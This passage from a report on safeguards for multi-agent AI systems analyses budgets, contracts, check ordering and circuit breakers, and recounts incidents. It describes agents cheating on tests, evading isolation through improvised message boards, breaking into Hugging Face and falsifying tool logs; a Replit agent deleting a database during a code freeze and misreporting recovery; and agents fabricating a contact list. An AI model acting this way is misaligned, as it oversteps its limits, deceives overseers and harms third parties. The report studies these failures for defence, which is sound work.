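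3. Such actions occur at a rate that controls acting during the run do not influence.

Suppose irreversible events occur on average once every hundred years. The chance of at least one in ten years is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, regardless of how good the monitoring is. If the company halves the rate in advance by removing dangerous permissions, the chance falls to 4.9%. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the paper.

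The difficulty is in the premises. Some harms, such as the release of private data, fit the first premise well. A motor order fits it less well because the supplier may accept a cancellation.

The second premise fails whenever a system can hold an action between the agent's decision and its effect. Airlock held pending actions this way, and the pump company's approval rule does too. Nagaraj and Lee could reply that such a rule counts as prevention because somebody installed it in advance, but then their conclusion rules out much less, mainly safeguards that act after the harm.

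The third premise fails if a cascade needs several steps to reach its first irreversible action. For example, halting the wrong-date cascade early enough would prevent the order. Circuit breakers are therefore more useful against slower cascades than the argument implies. The premise is much more plausible when the first visible sign is the harm itself, as when an agent with the necessary permission deletes the only copy of a database. Prevention is the only safeguard that can work in such cases.

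Nagaraj and Lee also argue that adding agents doesn't reduce the risk from a shared model. If there is a 1% chance that a fault in the model makes every agent fail, then in the worst 1% of cases the whole group fails, whether it has ten agents or ten thousand. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance. The experiments with two-agent hand-overs give this some support, since failures were less closely linked when the agents ran different models.

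### Harm from agents that each keep to their limits

Limiting each agent does not automatically limit the group. Muruaga's theorem applies to a single chain of delegation, but the planner could delegate to two purchasing workers. If each had 0.56 of budget left, together they would have 1.12, more than the planner's 0.86.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) closes this gap by requiring that the budgets an agent hands out total no more than its own. If the planner may spend 50,000 euros, it can give one worker 30,000 and the other 20,000, but not 30,000 each. In 50 trials with three research agents, the allocations never broke this rule, but one agent used 56,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on a budget of 40,000. The software receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so it could stop the next call but not the one that overran. Orders are easier to control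 because the purchasing system has the price before it accepts one.

Budgets work for harm that adds up, such as spending. Other harm comes from a combination of actions, such as one agent reading confidential files and another emailing an outsider. Muruaga's scheme therefore lists pairs of actions that must not both occur in one session, and the gateway refuses whichever action of a pair comes second. If the gateway checks actions one at a time and every harmful outcome requires at least one listed pair, no permitted sequence of actions can produce any of those outcomes.

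This guarantee holds only if the list of harmful combinations is complete. In 544 test cases of data theft, the full list blocked every attack, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. A harmful combination that nobody has thought of would also get through, as would a known one spread over two sessions.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that beyond a certain point, contracts with individual agents are not enough to hold a group of people and agents to account. That result concerns who answers for an outcome, so it doesn't show that limits on the group's actions would fail to prevent harm.

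### What tight limits cost

Strict limits also stop useful work. Under Muruaga's scheme, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person granted those approvals. The stricter setting reduced the completion rate for banking tasks from 69% to 50%. But no attempt to send data or money to an attacker succeeded, even when the researcher inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run.

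For example, if the default cuts ceilings to 70% at each delegation, every delegate of an agent with a ceiling of 1 has a ceiling of at most 0.70, so none can send an outside email, which requires 0.78. A purchasing worker that has to write to suppliers would need a higher ceiling, which would also give it more power to do damage.

Ye and Tan found a smaller loss in a test of 70 programming problems. Limits on tokens and rounds of revision cut token use by 90%, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The fall could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss.

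One way to reduce the cost is to specify the result that matters and leave the agent free to choose how to achieve it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent with a budget of 2,000 euros:

1. The family and the agency write the budget and other conditions in a formal language that a computer can check.
2. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it also submits a proof that the conditions will hold throughout the action, whatever the tool replies.
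3. A separate program checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct. (The program is also called Airlock, but it has no connection with the containment system.)

The agent can divide the 2,000 euros among bookings as it likes, with no cap on each payment. The guarantee holds even for a hostile agent. In the example, a malicious email tells the agent to send the family's passport to a stranger. The program blocks the action without detecting the trick, because nobody can prove that the stranger is an approved recipient.

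Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee still requires an accurate description of what each tool can do, and it covers one agent under one contract. The conditions also have to refer to the right facts. If the pump company allowed orders only for parts that would otherwise run out, the purchasing worker could use the recorded delivery date of 5 June to produce a valid proof that it needed more motors, even though the order would be a mistake.

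### Checks that undo one another

A company may have separate checks for permission, budget and the quality of the evidence. A common way to combine them is to apply the strictest verdict, as Kaul and colleagues do with three sources of rules. This is sound if the checks only evaluate an action, but *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) shows that it can fail if one of them changes the action.

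Suppose the purchasing worker proposes to buy 2,000 motors at an outdated price of 9 euros each. The order totals 18,000 euros, below the limit of 20,000, so it passes the permission check. The evidence check then corrects the price to 19 euros. The order now costs 38,000 euros, which is over the limit, but the permission check approved it at 18,000.

The sequence also matters if the budget check can reduce the quantity. With 19,000 euros left in the budget, correcting the price first leads to an order for 1,000 motors, which uses all 19,000. If the budget check runs first, the cost is still 18,000 euros, so the check doesn't reduce the quantity, and the later price correction raises the cost to twice the remaining budget. Besanson compared the two sequences in 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, and they gave different results in 86.

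The remedy is to make all the corrections and then rerun every check on the final order. Besanson proves that this works under several assumptions, including that the corrections eventually end and that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. The latter assumption needs particular care with several agents, because two workers could each pass the budget check and then spend the same 19,000 euros. To prevent this, the purchasing system would have to reserve the money during the check.

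### Limits that nobody enforces

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that a group of agents will finish its work within a known number of attempts if the software enforces the limits, even when a later agent can send work back to an earlier one for repair. The maximum is the sum of the agents' individual attempt limits, multiplied by one more than the number of repairs allowed. Four agents with three attempts each and two repairs can therefore make at most 12 × 3 = 36 attempts. The agents must share one repair allowance. If each had its own, two agents could keep sending work back to each other forever, because each repair restores the attempts they have used.

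The researchers found six limits in their own work that they had declared but nothing enforced. One was a condition of a proposition in the paper. They also found 47 faulty checks in software they had already reviewed and released. Some of these checks passed if the file they were meant to inspect was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting its work.

After the researchers repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work got through. When they tried new kinds of damage on the same checks, 23.3% got through. The first result showed only that the checks could catch the kinds of damage used to improve them.

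A plain limit on actions is easier to test than a check on quality, because the tester doesn't have to imagine what might go wrong. The pump company can submit an unapproved order for 20,001 euros in a copy of its system and see whether the purchasing system rejects it. The company should then try to place the same order by email and through every other route the agents can use.

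## Incidents and observed runs of multi-agent systems

The best-documented cascade among AI agents happened in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because nobody staged it, it is better evidence than an experiment of what an unforeseen cascade can look like. OpenAI summarised the events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and also published a longer technical report. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

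### From one note to 700 agents

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, exploit a given weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents could install software from a shared internal service. In May, during training, an agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and came to use the service as a message board.

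The agents' activity broke the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the test.

On 11 July one agent got internal data out of Hugging Face's servers, and others on the board copied the method. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI graded the test. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

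The spread was mostly of behavior, as in Vaid's experiments with cheating. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped because it judged that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one resumed. A few agents refused to take part.

A false claim also helped keep the attack going. Many agents had already worked out the data they were supposed to bring back, but messages on the board warned that the grader would reject answers they had worked out themselves. OpenAI's grader did not check for this, so these agents could have passed days earlier.

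The 90% figure applies only to agents already on the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. A breaker set to trip when 10% of all agents had joined in would never have tripped.

METR's figures are approximate. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and it could redact what they published. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

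### Four warnings in eight weeks

OpenAI had several chances to stop the cascade:

| Date | What staff or monitoring noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn what it meant |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to the test and the board, and advised that the test need not stop |
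| 5 July | An alert after the shared service had failed | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests involving credentials | Stopped the test, and within days shut down the models behind most of the activity |

On 27 June the signal and the threshold both worked, and the alert went off. The responders found the message board but judged that the test could continue, so a lower threshold would not have changed the outcome.

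The alert on 5 July came too late. Agents had held administrator rights over the service since 26 June, and responders discovered this only after the service had collapsed. A traffic limit might have tripped earlier, but OpenAI gives no trigger values, so it is hard to tell how much lower the limit needed to be.

Messages between agents would in principle have been a better signal. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so the normal number of messages was zero, and a breaker could have tripped at the first one. But the breaker would have had to recognise a message, and the new board stored its messages in a different form from the old one, so a search for the old form would have missed them. A broader measure might have worked, such as the share of the service's activity that was ordinary software installation. METR's impression was that, apart from the messages, less than 5% of the entries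 in that part of the service came from ordinary use.

The agents' own logs would have been a poor source for any signal, because METR found falsified records of tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these falsifications seemed to be small tests, but agents that can falsify a few records may be able to hide more.

### Why the wipe did not last

The July rebuild was a reasonable response to a compromised service. It closed a known weakness and removed the credentials agents had been sharing, but it left the causes of the cascade in place.

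The agents still had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the new board were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents also ran on a model that had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. In Vaid's experiments, fresh agents lost most of the cheating habit because it was in the old conversation. At OpenAI, the habit was probably in the model itself, so every new agent started with it. On 8 July, agents set up two boards within hours of each other, and the agent that founded the larger one did not know about the other.

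Another relapse followed on 19 July, when agents running a different model found access material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator rights. A complete reset would therefore have had to cover the service, the tasks, the model and everything the agents had stored.

Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI's own controls, ended the attack by locking out the remaining agents on 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed anything. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified, had already stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them.

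### Safeguards that were off for the test

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with the software and instructions that ordinary users get.

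Both results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. However, OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring for this behaviour, so the claim about an early alert is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar cascade. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for them. The decision of 27 June shows that an alert does not guarantee a halt.

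After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule staff would have been expected to pause the test if they had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

The rule may still be too slow to prevent the first harm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a halt could take an hour. On 11 July the first data left Hugging Face at 04:38, and the number of agents taking part began to rise steeply at about 06:00. A halt an hour after the first theft, at 05:38, would have come too late to prevent it but early enough to keep most of the agents out. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

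### A code freeze that nothing enforced

A well-known incident from July 2025 involved only one agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's production database anyway, then wrongly told him that he could not restore it.

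The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. A circuit breaker would have been little use because the first visible sign of trouble was the deletion itself. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, which limits what an agent can do even if it ignores its instructions.

By contrast, software did enforce the limits on OpenAI's agents. The limits failed because the agents found weaknesses in the shared service, which gave them a route that the limits did not cover.

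### Few documented outages

Few public outage reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several language-model agents causing a failure together. The most similar large outage involved ordinary automated programs. In October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services were updating the internet addresses of a database service. The slower copy checked that its set of addresses was newer than the one in use, but the check was out of date by the time it acted, and it replaced a new set with an old one. A clean-up step then deleted the old set. Each program had followed its rules, but the service was left with no addresses, and engineers had to restore them by hand.

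*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a smaller case in which false content spread among language models. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Over four days, they each spent more than eight hours looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

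No call failed and nothing crashed, so a breaker that counted errors would have stayed closed. A time limit on each task would have stopped the search without detecting the mistake.

There may be other cases like OpenAI's. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. But companies have published too few detailed accounts for anyone to estimate how common such cascades are.

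### The Berkeley study of 1,642 runs

Test runs are much easier to collect than incidents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, gathered more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks (1,642 according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). Experts first examined 150 traces and used them to define 14 kinds of failure. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that the experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A language model then applied the 14 labels to the full collection.

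| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (16%), not recognising when to stop (12%), disobeying the task description (12%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against their own stated reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%), not asking for clarification (7%) |
| Checking the work | 24% | Checking wrongly (9%), checking too little (8%), stopping too early (6%) |

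The 32% includes failures that an agent can produce alone, such as drifting off its task or acting against its own reasoning, so it is not the share of failures that spread. The kinds that most clearly involve a hand-over are not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, which together make up about 10% of failures. None of the 14 labels records whether an error reached a second agent and did more harm there, so the study gives no rate for cascades.

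The 32% is also a share of failures rather than of runs. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used the same labels and found coordination failures in 62% to 68% of conversations between small models. One conversation can have several labels, so this range does not contradict the 32%.

The seven frameworks are research systems that were run on test problems, and a language model labelled most of the traces. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, is wrong to call them production systems and to say that human experts annotated every trace. Meiklejohn also reports that the model agreed with the experts 94% of the time. Single labels still deserve some caution, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different language models can disagree about why the same run failed.

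The types of failure also depend on the kind of system. The agents in the Berkeley traces shared a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private records. In its comparison, some new kinds of failure arise in that setting, but repeated steps, the most common failure in the Berkeley data, do not. A company whose agents deal with its suppliers' agents could therefore see a different mix of failures.

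### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

A collection of traces can only contain failures that happened while somebody was recording. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how quickly new kinds turn up. Its researchers sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 broad categories and 26 detailed ones, then drew random samples:

| Failed runs sampled | Detailed categories found |
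|---|---|
| 50 | 81% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 500 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 99% |

Fifty runs were enough to find every broad category of failure. The rarest detailed categories included misreading tool results and sharing information poorly, either of which can easily start a cascade.

This is encouraging for engineers who want to know the main ways agents fail, but less so for those who set thresholds, which depend on the details. If a kind of failure occurs in one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing it in 150 runs is only 14%. The full 3,211 runs contain all 26 categories by definition, so the study cannot show how many kinds of failure are still missing.

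Observed runs also confirm that errors are a weak signal. *MAESTRO* found that failed runs often finish without any hard error.

### The Australian government's report on agent risks

Australia's industry department published *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* in August 2026. The department funded the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write the report, which does not commit the government to anything. The report attributes cascading reliability failures to three conditions, all present at the pump company: agents hand over work in ordinary language, they share a model, and nothing checks their work against the overall task.

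The evidence for this account is fairly good. In Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This supports the concern about shared models and suggests that switching to a different model removes only part of the problem. The invented list in the AI Village spread even though the agents came from several companies.

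The six controls that the report recommends against cascading failures rest more on expert judgement:

| Control | Support given in the report | Likely effect on the pump company's wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed sequence of steps where the task doesn't need an agent | Advice from Anthropic's engineers | Depends on whether the programmer knew how the supplier writes dates |
| Check the final result against the original task | None for the control itself | Catches the error if the checker reads the supplier's email |
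| Use different models | Evidence that models share errors, but no test of the remedy | Helps if the second model also reads the email |
| Hand over work in set fields instead of free text | A cited source and the experience of GitHub's engineers | Little, because a date field accepts 5 June as readily as 6 May |
| Look for anomalies at each hand-over | None | May flag a 30-day gap without motors |
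| Return to an earlier saved state | None | Repairs the plan but does not cancel the order |

A control without a citation may still be useful. The Berkeley researchers tested a check against the overall task, and Meiklejohn gives the improvement as 15.6%. The report ranks set fields among the most effective measures, which is plausible when the problem is missing information. In its example, a booking agent stops because the departure airport is blank.

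The report also has useful advice on the problem OpenAI had on 27 June, when people saw the warning and misjudged it. It suggests slipping known faults into the material reviewers see and measuring how many they catch under their normal workload. A company could test its on-call staff this way without predicting the next cascade.

### Cascades that never became incidents

When a circuit breaker with a fixed threshold stops a cascade in its first minute, there is usually no damage and nobody writes a report. Incident records therefore include breakers' failures but hardly any of their successes. Ten published incidents could mean that breakers stopped none of 10 cascades, or that they stopped 99% of 1,000.

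The Hugging Face incident shows how easily a successful intervention could go unrecorded. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, the public would probably never have heard about the message board. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. A similar cascade that stayed inside one company might never become public.

False trips are missing from the records for much the same reason, since a needless halt is seldom news. The twelve wrongly blocked jobs in Shaikh and colleagues' operating record are a rare exception. Without such figures, no one can tell whether a lower threshold would have been worth the additional false trips.

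A company can collect the missing figures itself. Whenever a breaker trips, the company could let a copy of the run continue in a sealed environment with simulated tools and see whether a cascade develops. If 8 of 40 such copies turned into cascades, about one in five trips would have prevented a cascade, although with so few runs the true share could be from 10% to 35%. The company would also have to examine a random sample of runs in which the breaker did not trip, because those runs include the cascades it missed.
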